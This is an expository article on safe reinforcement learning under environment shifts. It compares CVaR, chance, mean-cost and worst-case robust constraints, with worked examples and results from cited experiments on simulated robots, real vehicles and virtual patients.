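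Constraining CVaR gives a guarantee under shifts that limiting mean cost does not. The guarantee covers fewer shifts than it first appears to, and for yes-or-no violations a stricter chance constraint gives the same protection.

### The formula and the training algorithm

Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev introduced a formula for CVaR in 2000 that an algorithm can optimise:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

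Here $\nu$ is a cutoff, and $(C-\nu)^+$ is the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. The best cutoff is the cost that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes from the rest. For the policy whose cost is 100 in a tenth of episodes and zero in the others, with $\alpha=0.1$ and a cutoff of 50, the average excess is 5. The formula then gives $50+5/0.1=100$, the average cost of the worst tenth.

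Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, used this formula to train policies under a CVaR constraint. Their algorithm runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and then makes three updates:

1. It raises the cutoff if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the episodes reached it, and lowers the cutoff if fewer did.
2. It adjusts the policy to do better at the task and to make episodes above the cutoff less likely. The penalty on each of these episodes is its excess cost times $\lambda/\alpha$, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier.
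3. It raises $\lambda$ if the estimated CVaR is over budget and lowers it otherwise.

The algorithm updates the cutoff fastest and the multiplier slowest. Chow and colleagues prove that it converges to a locally optimal policy in problems with finitely many states and actions, under standard conditions on the step sizes.

Newer methods estimate the tail separately for each state and action with a *distributional critic*, a neural network that predicts the distribution of future cost instead of only its average. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) penalises actions whose predicted CVaR is high. One version assumes future cost is normally distributed, so at $\alpha=0.1$ CVaR is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. For the policy that costs 100 in a tenth of episodes, this formula gives a CVaR of 63 instead of the true 100, because the policy's costs are far from normally distributed.

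A *quantile critic* avoids this assumption. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that predicts many quantiles of future cost, the highest of which are averaged to estimate CVaR. To learn the 90th percentile, training penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction settles at a cost that one outcome in ten exceeds.

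### Yes-or-no violations

Suppose an episode costs 1 if it contains a collision and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the collision probability. If $p$ is below $\alpha$, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes contains every collision, and its average cost is $p/\alpha$. If $p$ is higher, every episode in that fraction has a collision and the average is 1. So

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\Big\{1,\frac{p}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

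With $\alpha=0.1$ and a CVaR limit of 0.01, the collision probability must be at most 0.001. A chance constraint with a risk level of 0.001 allows exactly the same policies, and so does a limit of 0.001 on the average number of collisions. All three constraints therefore give the same best policy, with the same violation probability after any shift.

If a CVaR-constrained policy has fewer collisions after a shift than one trained with a chance constraint of 0.01, that is because the CVaR limit was ten times stricter. For the example robot, whose return is proportional to its speed, the stricter limit lowers return by 1.6%, whichever of the three constraints imposes it.

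### Costs of different sizes

CVaR adds information when some violations are worse than others. The four invented policies from the first section all have a mean cost of 10, but their tails differ:

| Policy | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 100 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost 10 in every episode | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost 20 in half of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
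| Cost 1,000 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

A CVaR constraint with a budget of 25 rejects the first and last policies at either level. Those two policies look equally bad at a level of 0.1, and only the smaller level shows how severe the rarest episodes are.

A CVaR constraint also limits the chance of going over budget. If the worst tenth of episodes cost at most 25 on average, at most a tenth of all episodes can cost more than 25. For a higher cost $a$, the limit is

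$$\mathbb{P}(C\ge a)\le\frac{\alpha d}{a},$$

which is $\alpha$ times the limit that Markov's inequality gives for a mean-cost constraint. A cost of 250 can then occur in at most 1% of episodes, compared with 10% under a mean-cost budget of 25.

A policy that goes over its cost budget less often than another can still have a worse CVaR. Tetteh and Fleming trained one policy on a version of PointGoal1 with one hazard and another on a version with two. The first went over budget in 10% of test episodes, and its ten highest-cost episodes had an average cost of 41. The second went over budget in 6%, but its ten highest-cost episodes had an average cost of 116. It also earned no reward.

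### The worst tenfold reweighting

CVaR has a second definition, its *dual form*, which connects it to shifts. If $P$ is the nominal distribution of episodes, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[C]\quad\text{over all } Q \text{ with } \frac{dQ}{dP}\le\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

CVaR is the highest mean cost that a shift can produce if it makes no episode more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely. For example, when $\alpha=0.1$, the most harmful shift makes each episode in the costliest tenth ten times as likely. The probabilities of those episodes then add up to 1, so no other episodes occur. The mean cost becomes the original average over that tenth, which is the CVaR.

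The formula with the cutoff gives the same result. For any allowed $Q$ and any $\nu$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C]\le\nu+\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]\le\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(C-\nu)^+\big],$$

and the smallest value of the right-hand side is CVaR.

The table's column for CVaR at 0.1 therefore also gives each policy's mean cost after the worst tenfold reweighting. The mean stays at 10 for the policy with a cost of 10 in every episode, but rises from 10 to 100 for the policy with a cost of 100 in a tenth of episodes.

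A policy that meets a CVaR constraint thus keeps its *mean* cost within the budget after any such shift, though its CVaR may still go over. In the collision example, the probability of a collision starts at 0.001 or less and cannot exceed 0.01 after a shift that makes no episode more than ten times as likely.

A shift in the mean of a normal distribution doesn't meet that condition, because the likelihood ratio has no upper bound. If the collision probability is 0.001 and the car's average stopping point moves one standard deviation towards the wall, the probability rises about 18-fold to 0.018, almost twice the limit of 0.01.

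The constraint still keeps the probability within the limit of 0.01 when the movement is smaller. After a move of half a standard deviation, the probability is 0.0048. The guarantee doesn't cover this shift, because stopping points more than 4.9 standard deviations from the old average become over ten times as likely, but those points are too rare to matter here. The largest movement that keeps the probability at or below 0.01 is 0.76 standard deviations. With the same $\alpha$ and a limit of 0.0001, the largest allowable movement is only 0.55 standard deviations, because the same movement multiplies the probability of rarer events by more.

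The dual form also excludes costs that never occurred before the shift. CVaR and expected cost are both zero for the robot in the earlier example, which always travels at 99% of its speed limit, because neither measures how close safe episodes come to the limit.

### Changes in the dynamics

The dual form reweights whole episodes, while a worn tyre changes what happens at each step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) connects the two by showing that CVaR equals the expected cost under the worst changes to the transition probabilities, within a budget for the whole episode. If a shift multiplies the probability of each transition by some factor, the product of these factors along any episode must be at most $1/\alpha$.

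With $\alpha=0.1$, the guarantee covers a shift that makes one transition ten times as likely and leaves the rest of the episode unchanged, or one that multiplies the probability of every transition in a 1,000-step episode by 1.0023. If each factor were 1.01 instead, the product would be about 21,000, far above the limit of 10. A small change in dynamics at every step can therefore exceed a limit that seems large for a single step.

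In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ni and Lai (2024) study how to keep CVaR itself within budget after a shift. If the shift can make no outcome more than $K$ times as likely, the worst possible CVaR at level $\alpha$ after the shift equals the CVaR at level $\alpha/K$ before it. To keep the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes within budget when $K = 10$, a designer would therefore constrain the average cost of the worst hundredth during training. Ni and Lai apply the limit $K$ to each transition, but for an episode's total cost, the equality holds only if $K$ limits the likelihood ratio of the whole episode.

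They also cover a related measure, *entropic value at risk* (EVaR), which is the highest mean cost within a KL divergence of $-\ln\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.99$ the divergence is 0.01 nats, and a collision probability of 0.0001 gives an EVaR of 0.0038, the same worst case as in the earlier KL calculation. For a yes-or-no violation, constraining EVaR is equivalent to imposing the KL version of the robust chance constraint, including its extremely strict risk levels.

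The link between CVaR and changed dynamics also led to a planning method that works backwards through an episode and passes part of the risk budget to each step. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a small counterexample in which the method picks an action with a calculated CVaR return of 100 but a true value of 0, even though a better action was available. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failure to a gap between the value the method calculates for a policy and that policy's actual CVaR. The dual form is correct, and the three-update algorithm doesn't rely on this method. But Ni and Lai recommend the planning method for solving their robust problem, so a policy planned that way may be less safe than its calculated value suggests.

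### Limiting the tail of single steps

A designer can apply CVaR to the costs of single steps instead of episode totals. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, do this for a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. An *optimized certainty equivalent* replaces the excess term in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with another function $g$, and for costs it has the form

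$$\min_{\nu}\big\{\nu+\mathbb{E}[g(C-\nu)]\big\}.$$

Choosing $g(x)=x^+/\alpha$ gives CVaR.

The single-step version is easier to train. Once the cutoffs are fixed, the problem is an ordinary CMDP with modified rewards, so a standard algorithm such as PPO can solve it. Lee and colleagues prove that replacing the constraint with a penalty is then exact, as long as some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin for every cutoff near the best one. They point out that earlier work on episode-level CVaR does not prove such a result.

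But single-step CVaR doesn't depend on whether unsafe steps are spread across episodes or concentrated in a few. Suppose episodes have 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs 1. One policy has ten unsafe steps in every episode, and another has 100 unsafe steps in a tenth of episodes and none in the others. Both are unsafe in 1% of steps, so they have the same single-step CVaR at 0.1, but their episode-level CVaRs are 10 and 100. The matching robustness guarantee covers shifts that make the policy spend at most $1/\alpha$ times as much of its time in any situation, but it doesn't limit how many episodes contain a violation.

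### Can training bring the tail within budget?

A CVaR constraint can only help after a shift if training can satisfy it before the shift. Tetteh and Fleming tested this on nine simulated tasks, each with a cost budget of 25. They called a policy *tail-safe* if its ten highest-cost episodes out of 100 averaged at most 25.

They first examined five standard algorithms that limit mean cost. On three navigation tasks, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, and no policy was tail-safe. The dual form implies that some tenfold reweighting of the same episodes would raise the overall mean cost to that level.

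They then tried four kinds of stronger constraint on PointGoal1:

- A network predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation, and the policy pursues reward only where it can.
- The policy receives the unspent part of the budget as an input and pays a penalty once the budget runs out.
- The multiplier on cost depends on the tail of the ten most recent training episodes.
- A quantile critic penalises actions with a high predicted tail cost.

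None of the four approaches made a policy tail-safe. As the penalties increased, return fell towards zero, while the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130. Most settings had only one training run, but all four failed in the same way.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go. On one navigation task, only 7% of episodes stayed within the safety budget. On another, the episodes that stayed within it earned almost no reward. In such a task, no weighting of the tail will produce a policy that is both safe and useful unless training finds a different way to do the task.

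The tasks in which simulated robots run under a speed limit were easier. Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, combines a quantile critic with exploration that favours actions with uncertain but possibly good results. The table compares it with other methods on two tasks. Each cell gives the return, then the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

| Method | What training penalises | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
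|---|---|---|---|
| OQ-SAC | Tail cost | 2,868, 0 | 877, 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC, mean-cost version | Mean cost | 2,948, 0 | 1,246, 0.5 |
| WCSAC | Tail cost | 2,756, 0 | 1,016, 180 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, budget 25 | Mean cost | 3,255, 597 | 1,164, 97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, budget 10 or 5 | Mean cost | 1,693, 0 | 1,000, 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, budget 25 | Mean cost | 3,146, 581 | 517, 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, budget 5 | Mean cost | not tail-safe | 1,319, 0 |

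Limiting mean cost to a smaller budget was enough to make the tail safe in three of the four cases. On HalfCheetah, the smaller budget left SAC-Lagrangian with a much lower return than OQ-SAC. On Hopper, the two tail-safe policies with the highest returns came from methods that penalised mean cost.

The two versions of OQ-SAC give the closest comparison between a tail penalty and a mean penalty, because on Hopper they differ only in whether the penalty averages the highest quarter of the predicted costs or all of them. The mean-cost version earned a higher return and had an equally safe tail. This gives no sign that the tail penalty helped, but with three training runs each and large differences between runs, it doesn't show that the mean penalty is better. The results for smaller budgets come from one training run each.

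None of these tests included a shift. Hazard positions in the navigation tasks changed each episode but followed the same rule as in training. A tail cost of zero also does not show how far below the speed limit the robots ran.

### Errors in estimating the tail

With 100 test episodes, a CVaR estimate at level 0.1 uses only the worst ten. If the violation is a yes-or-no event such as a collision, the estimate is 0 with no collisions and 0.1 with one, so the test can't measure values near a limit of 0.01. That limit allows a collision probability of at most 0.001, but a policy with a probability of 0.01 still has a 37% chance of finishing all 100 episodes without a collision. By the rule of three, showing that the probability is at most 0.001 takes about 3,000 episodes without a collision, the same number as for a chance constraint.

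The same problem affects costs of different sizes. The policy that costs 1,000 in 1% of episodes also has a 37% chance of incurring no cost in 100 episodes, which would make its estimated CVaR zero instead of 100.

Sample estimates of CVaR are also too low on average, because the formula minimizes over cutoffs and the minimizing cutoff is fitted to the particular sample. If a tenth of episodes contain a collision, the true CVaR at 0.1 is 1, but the average estimate from 100 episodes is about 0.88.

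During training, the errors affect the policy itself. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) note in *BCPPO* that CVaR gradients estimated from sampled episodes can become noisier in proportion to $1/\alpha$. So if a designer follows Ni and Lai's rule and allows for a tenfold shift by moving from the worst tenth of episodes to the worst hundredth, training also becomes harder.

Hou and colleagues' method keeps a mean-cost constraint, trains five cost critics on different random parts of the data, and penalizes actions on which the critics disagree, all without estimating the tail. They compared it with three mean-cost methods and three tail-aware ones on five tasks, using an artificial cost with occasional spikes. No other method achieved both a higher return and a lower CVaR than theirs on any task. They stress that disagreement between critics is not a tail probability and does not guarantee safety.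 They ran all their comparisons in an unchanged environment.

Overestimates can be harmful too. In a small maze, McCarthy and colleagues gave an agent a choice between a short path with a small risk of a very high cost and a longer path with a fixed, acceptable cost. A policy trained with WCSAC took neither and never reached the goal. They attribute this to an overestimate of the longer path's cost, which the agent never corrected because it explored too little. Their remedy, which OQ-SAC adapts, is to explore with optimistic estimates of reward and cost while training the final policy on its estimated CVaR.

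### Experiments with a shift

Some experiments do train with CVaR and then change the environment, but they measure return instead of safety.

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) apply a CVaR constraint to low returns instead of safety costs. Their algorithm, CPPO, requires the average return of the worst episodes to stay above a threshold. They motivate the constraint with a bound on how much a shift can change expected return. The bound is proportional to the gap in expected future return between the best and worst states, and the constraint is meant to narrow that gap by improving the worst outcomes.

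Ten policies per method were trained on simulated robots, then tested with the robots' mass changed or noise added to their observations. CPPO kept a higher return than ordinary PPO, most clearly on Swimmer and Hopper. But its return was already higher before the shift, at 183 against 122 on Swimmer and 3,145 against 2,726 on Hopper, so its lead afterward doesn't prove that the shift reduced its return by less. An earlier CVaR method's return hardly changed, but on Hopper it was only about 1,000 before the shift.

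*Adversarial training examples* are another way to prepare for low returns. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generative model to produce whole episodes, steered it towards low-return episodes, and trained the policy on them, which approximately optimises the CVaR of return. They report that their policies outperformed other robust methods when physical parameters varied, but this comparison also measured return.

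A policy with a higher return after a shift may still have more violations, as the reward-maximising sensor errors in Car-Run showed, so results for return can't replace results on safety. Experiments that measure safety after a change in dynamics started from a policy that constrained mean cost rather than CVaR. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020), for example, return fell and costs went further over the limit.

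Published experiments don't seem to include a direct comparison of CVaR and mean-cost constraints under a shift. To make one, researchers could train one policy with a CVaR constraint and another with a mean-cost budget low enough to match the first policy's return in the nominal environment, then run both in the same altered environment. If 0.5% of one policy's episodes and 1% of the other's contained a violation there, about 4,700 episodes per policy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

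## Do worst-case formulations make safety hold up, and at what price?

A chance constraint or a CVaR constraint normally describes one environment, so any protection it gives after a shift is indirect. A worst-case formulation instead lets the designer specify the possible shifts and requires the policy to stay safe under all of them. Experiments since 2022 have mostly found lower constraint costs after a shift with this training, but the loss of return has ranged from almost nothing to more than half.

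### Worst environment, worst moment or worst episode

Researchers use "worst case" to mean the worst environment in an uncertainty set, the worst moment of an episode, or the worst episode a policy can produce. Only the first meaning involves an environment shift.

A *peak-cost constraint* limits the highest cost at any single step instead of the sum over all steps. Suppose one car has ten scrapes that cost 1 each, and another has one crash that costs 10. Their total costs are equal, but only the crash exceeds a peak limit of 2. A policy that meets the constraint in a simulator can still violate it in reality, so *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) combines the constraint with an uncertainty set.

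A limit on the worst episode requires the cost to stay within budget with probability 1, or *almost surely*. A policy that meets this requirement exactly will still meet it after any shift that only changes how likely existing outcomes are, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. The policy can fail the requirement if a shift makes a new outcome possible. In some environments, the requirement is impossible to meet even before a shift. In the braking example, the normal distribution gives every stopping point some probability, so no distance from the wall is enough.

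Saute gives the policy its remaining safety budget as an input and is designed to keep nearly every episode within that budget. As and colleagues used it to train a policy to balance a pole on a cart, varying the physics during training. The policy still went over budget when the test physics differed. Adding a penalty for uncertain physics brought it back within budget, with a small loss of return.

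### The robust constraint

A *robust CMDP* replaces the single nominal environment with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible dynamics. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, describes this set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the available data. With $P_0$ for the nominal dynamics, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P_0}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d .$$

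The policy must stay within budget even in the environment where its expected cost is highest. Many versions, including Chen and colleagues' definition, also replace the nominal return with the lowest return across the set of environments. This makes the problem harder because the worst environment for return may not be the worst for cost, as noted by As and colleagues. For the robot whose return grows with its speed, the weakest motor gives the lowest return and the strongest gives the most violations.

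When there are few enough states and actions to list, a program can solve the problem by working backwards from the end of the episode. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) presents an algorithm of this kind, which keeps a running account of the budget as part of the state:

1. For each state and action at the last step, it draws a number of next states from a simulator and estimates the nominal transition probabilities.
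2. It builds an uncertainty set around the estimate.
3. It finds the distribution in the set that gives the lowest future return and, separately, the one that gives the worst future cost.
4. Among the actions whose worst-case cost is acceptable, up to a small tolerance, it chooses the one with the highest worst-case return.
5. It records the resulting values, moves back one step and repeats the process.

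Suppose an action leads to a future cost of 0 with probability 0.90, 5 with probability 0.09 and 100 with probability 0.01. The expected future cost is 1.45. If the uncertainty set allows a total variation distance of 0.01, the worst distribution moves 0.01 of probability from the outcome with cost 0 to the one with cost 100, which raises the expected cost to 2.45. The algorithm makes a similar adjustment at every earlier step, so these increases accumulate over the episode.

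The constraint still limits only a mean, so a policy that meets it may have a few episodes far over the budget. To limit the probability of a rare violation, the designer has to count at most one violation per episode and set the budget to the accepted risk. The constraint then becomes a robust chance constraint, with the same extremely strict requirements for rare events.

### Why rectangular sets make policies cautious

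The backward calculation treats each state separately, so it needs a *rectangular* uncertainty set, in which an imagined adversary chooses the transition probabilities for each state and action independently of its choices elsewhere. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) explains that in the most common version, the adversary also sees the policy's action before choosing. According to Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, even evaluating one policy without a rectangular set is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every large problem.

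Real shifts usually affect many states in the same way. Suppose a drone flies down a corridor past ten pillars, five on each side. A steady wind from the left pushes it towards the pillars on the right and causes four unsafe steps at each, or 20 in total. A steady wind from the right also causes 20. Both totals are within a limit of 25, but a rectangular adversary can set the wind separately at each pillar and raise the total to 40. The robust method therefore rejects this policy and gives up return to protect against a wind pattern that never occurs.

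Some uncertainty sets are so broad that no policy can satisfy the constraint. One type that *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) covers is the *contamination set*, in which the adversary controls each transition with probability $R$ and can send the system to any state. With $R=0.0001$, the adversary can cause a crash in 9.5% of 1,000-step episodes, even if the robot stands still. No policy can keep the worst-case crash probability below 1% unless $R$ is at most about 0.00001.

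Other sets may leave out the dangerous outcome, as KL and $\chi^2$ sets do if the nominal environment never produces it. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends Wasserstein sets, which allow new outcomes, for shifts like moving a policy to a slightly different robot arm. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) also point out in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* that the transitions that matter most in the worst case may be very rare in training data, so a program learning from experience has little information about them.

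### Training against the worst sensor errors

Liu and colleagues applied the worst-case idea to observations, using the same six tasks on which small sensor errors had made their ordinary policies unsafe. Their adversarial training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy while an adversary changes its observations within the permitted range.
2. Update the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, using the return and cost from these episodes.
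3. Update the adversary's predictions of reward and cost, and gradually widen the range of errors.

The permitted errors start small because strong ones would prevent the policy from exploring early in training. The table compares ordinary policies, robust policies trained against cost-maximising errors, and *smoothed* policies trained with a penalty for changing their action probabilities when observations change slightly. Smoothing is a technique from ordinary robust RL. The budget is 5.

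| Task | Return without errors: ordinary, robust | Loss of return | Cost under cost-maximising errors: ordinary, smoothed, robust | Robust policy's cost under reward-maximising errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561, 506 | 10% | 184, 14, 0.0 | 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 346, 263 | 24% | 79, 52, 3.0 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703, 615 | 12% | 66, 71, 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447, 270 | 40% | 39, 126, 1.4 | 9.0 |
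| Drone-Circle | 707, 310 | 56% | 24, 73, 0.9 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187, 122 | 35% | 67, 76, 1.9 | 9.0 |

Adversarial training brought cost within budget on all six tasks under the errors used in training. It reduced return by 10% on Car-Run and 56% on Drone-Circle. The Circle tasks probably lost more return because the rewarded path runs outside the safe region, so a policy that stays away from the edge must leave much of that path.

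The robust Car-Run policy appears to have learned to leave a safety margin. Cost-maximising errors raised its return from 506 to 553, so the car sped up almost to the ordinary policy's normal pace, yet it hardly ever broke a limit.

Smoothing reduced return less, but all six smoothed policies exceeded the cost budget, and on four tasks their costs were higher than the ordinary policies'. A smooth policy reacts only slightly to a small error, but a slight reaction may be enough to break a speed limit if the policy operates just below it. Training with random errors didn't protect the Car-Run policy either, and cost-maximising errors still raised its cost to 184.

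Liu and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within budget under the worst errors in the range stays within it under all the others. In practice, the adversary relies on predictions and can miss the worst errors. Policies trained against cost-maximising errors went over budget on five of the six tasks when the errors maximised reward instead. Policies trained against reward-maximising errors went over budget under those errors only on Drone-Run, where their cost was 6.6. But under cost-maximising errors, they had higher costs than the first group on five tasks and went slightly over budget on Drone-Circle and Ant-Circle.

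These results also leave rare violations largely unmeasured. The robust Car-Run policy's mean and standard deviation under cost-maximising errors are consistent with one unsafe step in 250 episodes. If so, the probability that an episode contains an unsafe step could still be as high as 2.2%.

### Training for changes in mass and friction

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prepared policies for changed dynamics by disturbing their actions during training. The policies steered a small simulated robot around obstacles. They earned reward for moving around and had no task to complete, because they were meant to guide another policy that would learn a task later.

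Zubia, Simão and Jansen tested trained policies in 64 environments, which combined eight multipliers for the robot's mass with eight for its friction, each ranging from 0.5 to 1.5. The table shows the mean cost in the worst of these environments for policies trained with random action noise.

| Weight of the noise in training | One obstacle, budget 5 | Five obstacles, budget 8 | Sixteen obstacles, budget 25 |
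|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| 0.12 | 874 | 843 | 90 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91 | 286 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 96 | 859 |
| 0.35 | 135 | 272 | 834 |

With one obstacle, two of the noise-trained policies stayed within budget in all 64 environments. No policy did so on the two harder courses, and with sixteen obstacles, a noise weight of 0.29 gave a higher worst-case cost than no noise. Policies trained with adversarial action noise or with a bonus for varied actions never stayed within budget in every environment. Zubia and colleagues trained only one batch of policies, so they warn against drawing conclusions about the best noise weight.

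Most policies were safe in the nominal environment and earned similar rewards for moving around. This suggests that robustness reduced mobility only slightly, but the movement reward doesn't measure how much return a policy would lose on a real task. A policy that stands still would be safe throughout the set, but it wouldn't be a useful guide.

A robust guide can also raise a learner's costs early in training. In the worst environment for the single-obstacle guide with a noise weight of 0.29, one type of learner had costs 195% higher in its first round of training than without a guide. On the five-obstacle course, however, a guide with the same noise weight kept the learner almost completely safe from the start when the robot had 1.5 times its normal mass and half its normal friction.

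### Limiting the peak cost

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' algorithm accounts for both the worst environment and the worst moment. After each batch of episodes, it compares a scaled measure of lost reward with the amount by which the highest predicted peak cost exceeds the limit, then updates the policy to reduce the larger of the two. The reward and cost predictions both allow for changed dynamics.

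They avoid a Lagrange multiplier because it can give the wrong answer for peak costs. In their example, one action earns 4 and ends the episode at no cost. The other earns 8, has a cost of 0.5 and lets the episode continue. The limit on the expected peak cost is 0.4 and the discount factor is 0.9. A policy that uses the same action probabilities at every step can earn at most 25.7, but the Lagrangian calculation gives 64.8.

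A policy could reach 64.8 by making one random choice at the start of each episode, taking the costly action throughout 80% of episodes and the free one throughout the rest. With either policy, the peak cost is 0.5 in 80% of episodes. The limit of 0.4 applies only to the expected peak, so most episodes can exceed it.

In one experiment, a cart had to balance a pole while staying within 1 unit of the centre of its track. Outside this safe region, the cost was the cart's distance from the centre, and the cost limit was 2. Gravity varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 in training and 2 in testing. The robust policy's peak cost was zero. The same algorithm trained without varied gravity also met the limit, but a standard algorithm for mean cost did not. However, the limit was loose, because it let the cart go twice as far from the centre as the safe region did.

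The other experiment limited the motor commands of a running robot. The robust policy had the lowest return of the four methods during training but the highest under altered gravity, and it stayed within its limit. Gravity varied less in this test than in training, so the result doesn't show how the policy would handle larger shifts. The constraint also depended only on the commands, so a simple limiter on the motors could have guaranteed it in any environment.

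### Penalising disagreement between simulators

SPiDR, the method from As and colleagues, penalizes variation between simulators instead of searching for a worst environment. At each training step, it runs the same state and action through several simulators with different physics and measures how much their predicted next states vary. It multiplies this variance by a constant $\lambda$ and adds the result to the cost, which discourages the policy from entering situations where small physical differences matter, such as a pole that is almost upright.

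As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks in altered environments, with some changes that were absent from training. SPiDR stayed within budget on all six tasks, while policies trained in one nominal environment and policies trained with domain randomisation went over budget on every task. RAMU, a robust method that adjusts its predictions of reward and cost for uncertain dynamics, performed about as well as SPiDR on four of the tasks but went over budget on a race-car task.

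They then moved policies from simulation to a small remote-controlled car and a four-legged robot. In five trials with the car and ten with the robot, SPiDR's average cost was within budget. Domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines.

SPiDR's caution did not reduce return in these tests. The car earned more return with SPiDR than with domain randomisation, under which it often drove past the target. On the four-legged robot, return fell short of simulation by similar amounts with both methods. With RAMU at its default settings, the robot completed only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. As and colleagues suggest this was because RAMU trained in a single nominal environment.

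Domain randomisation averages over varied simulators rather than preparing for the worst one. It still exceeded its safety budget in the test environment when As and colleagues widened the range of a simulated car's throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

SPiDR's guarantee also depends on $\lambda$ being large enough to cover the mismatch between simulation and reality. As and colleagues recommend starting with a high value and lowering it during real-world trials until the safety cost is close to the budget. Disagreement between the simulators can't reveal an error they all share. If none of them models the forces on a tyre, they may all make the same wrong prediction.

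### When the shift is larger than the set

A robust policy has no guarantee outside its uncertainty set, and how badly it fails there depends on how much margin it still has. In the speed example, the limit on the violation probability is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.02. A designer who prepares for motors up to 5% stronger lowers the target speed until a motor 5% stronger just meets the limit.

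| Strongest motor in the set | Return lost with the normal motor | Violations, 2% stronger | Violations, 5% stronger | Violations, 10% stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal motor only | 0% | 0.016 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 2% stronger | 2.0% | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.72 |
| 5% stronger | 4.8% | 0.000005 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 10% stronger | 9.1% | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | 0.001 |

If the real motor is 10% stronger, a policy prepared for 5% breaks the limit in 20% of episodes. This is much better than 95% but still 200 times the accepted risk. A larger set would have prevented this, but it would have lowered return by another 4 percentage points even if the motor never changed.

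*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) found much better protection outside the set when it tested treatment policies on virtual cancer patients. An ordinary policy's harm rate rose from 8.9% with no shift to 29.1% at the largest shift, a radius of 1. The robust policies' rates stayed at or below 1.7% throughout, although none had trained with a radius as large as 1. At the largest shift, the disease took an average of 25.1 months to progress under a policy trained with a radius of 0.5, compared with 17.5 months under the ordinary policy.

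This robustness barely reduced performance in the nominal environment. Avoiding harm and delaying the disease may call for similar treatment decisions, whereas a robot rewarded for speed has to slow down to become safer. The best training radius increased with the size of the shift, so a designer still needs some idea of how large the shift will be.

Gains in return can level off as the uncertainty set grows. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) measured return but not safety. Without a shift, robust training lowered return from 0.366 to between 0.33 and 0.35. Under a large shift, a training radius of 0.1 raised return from 0.037 to 0.214. Doubling the radius raised it only to 0.254, and larger sets added little.

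### Lowering the budget instead

The simplest alternative is to keep ordinary training and use a stricter limit. In the speed example, this can produce the same policy as worst-case training. Preparing for a 2% stronger motor lowers the target speed to 0.920, and so does limiting violations with the normal motor to about 0.00003. When there is only one way to be more careful, the uncertainty set is mainly useful for choosing how strict the limit should be.

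Lowering the budget for mean cost may not work when a policy already has almost no cost. Liu and colleagues' ordinary Drone-Run policy had zero cost without sensor errors, so it would satisfy any budget, but deliberately chosen sensor errors raised its cost to 79. To create a margin, a designer would have to lower the speed limit used in training or move the boundaries inwards.

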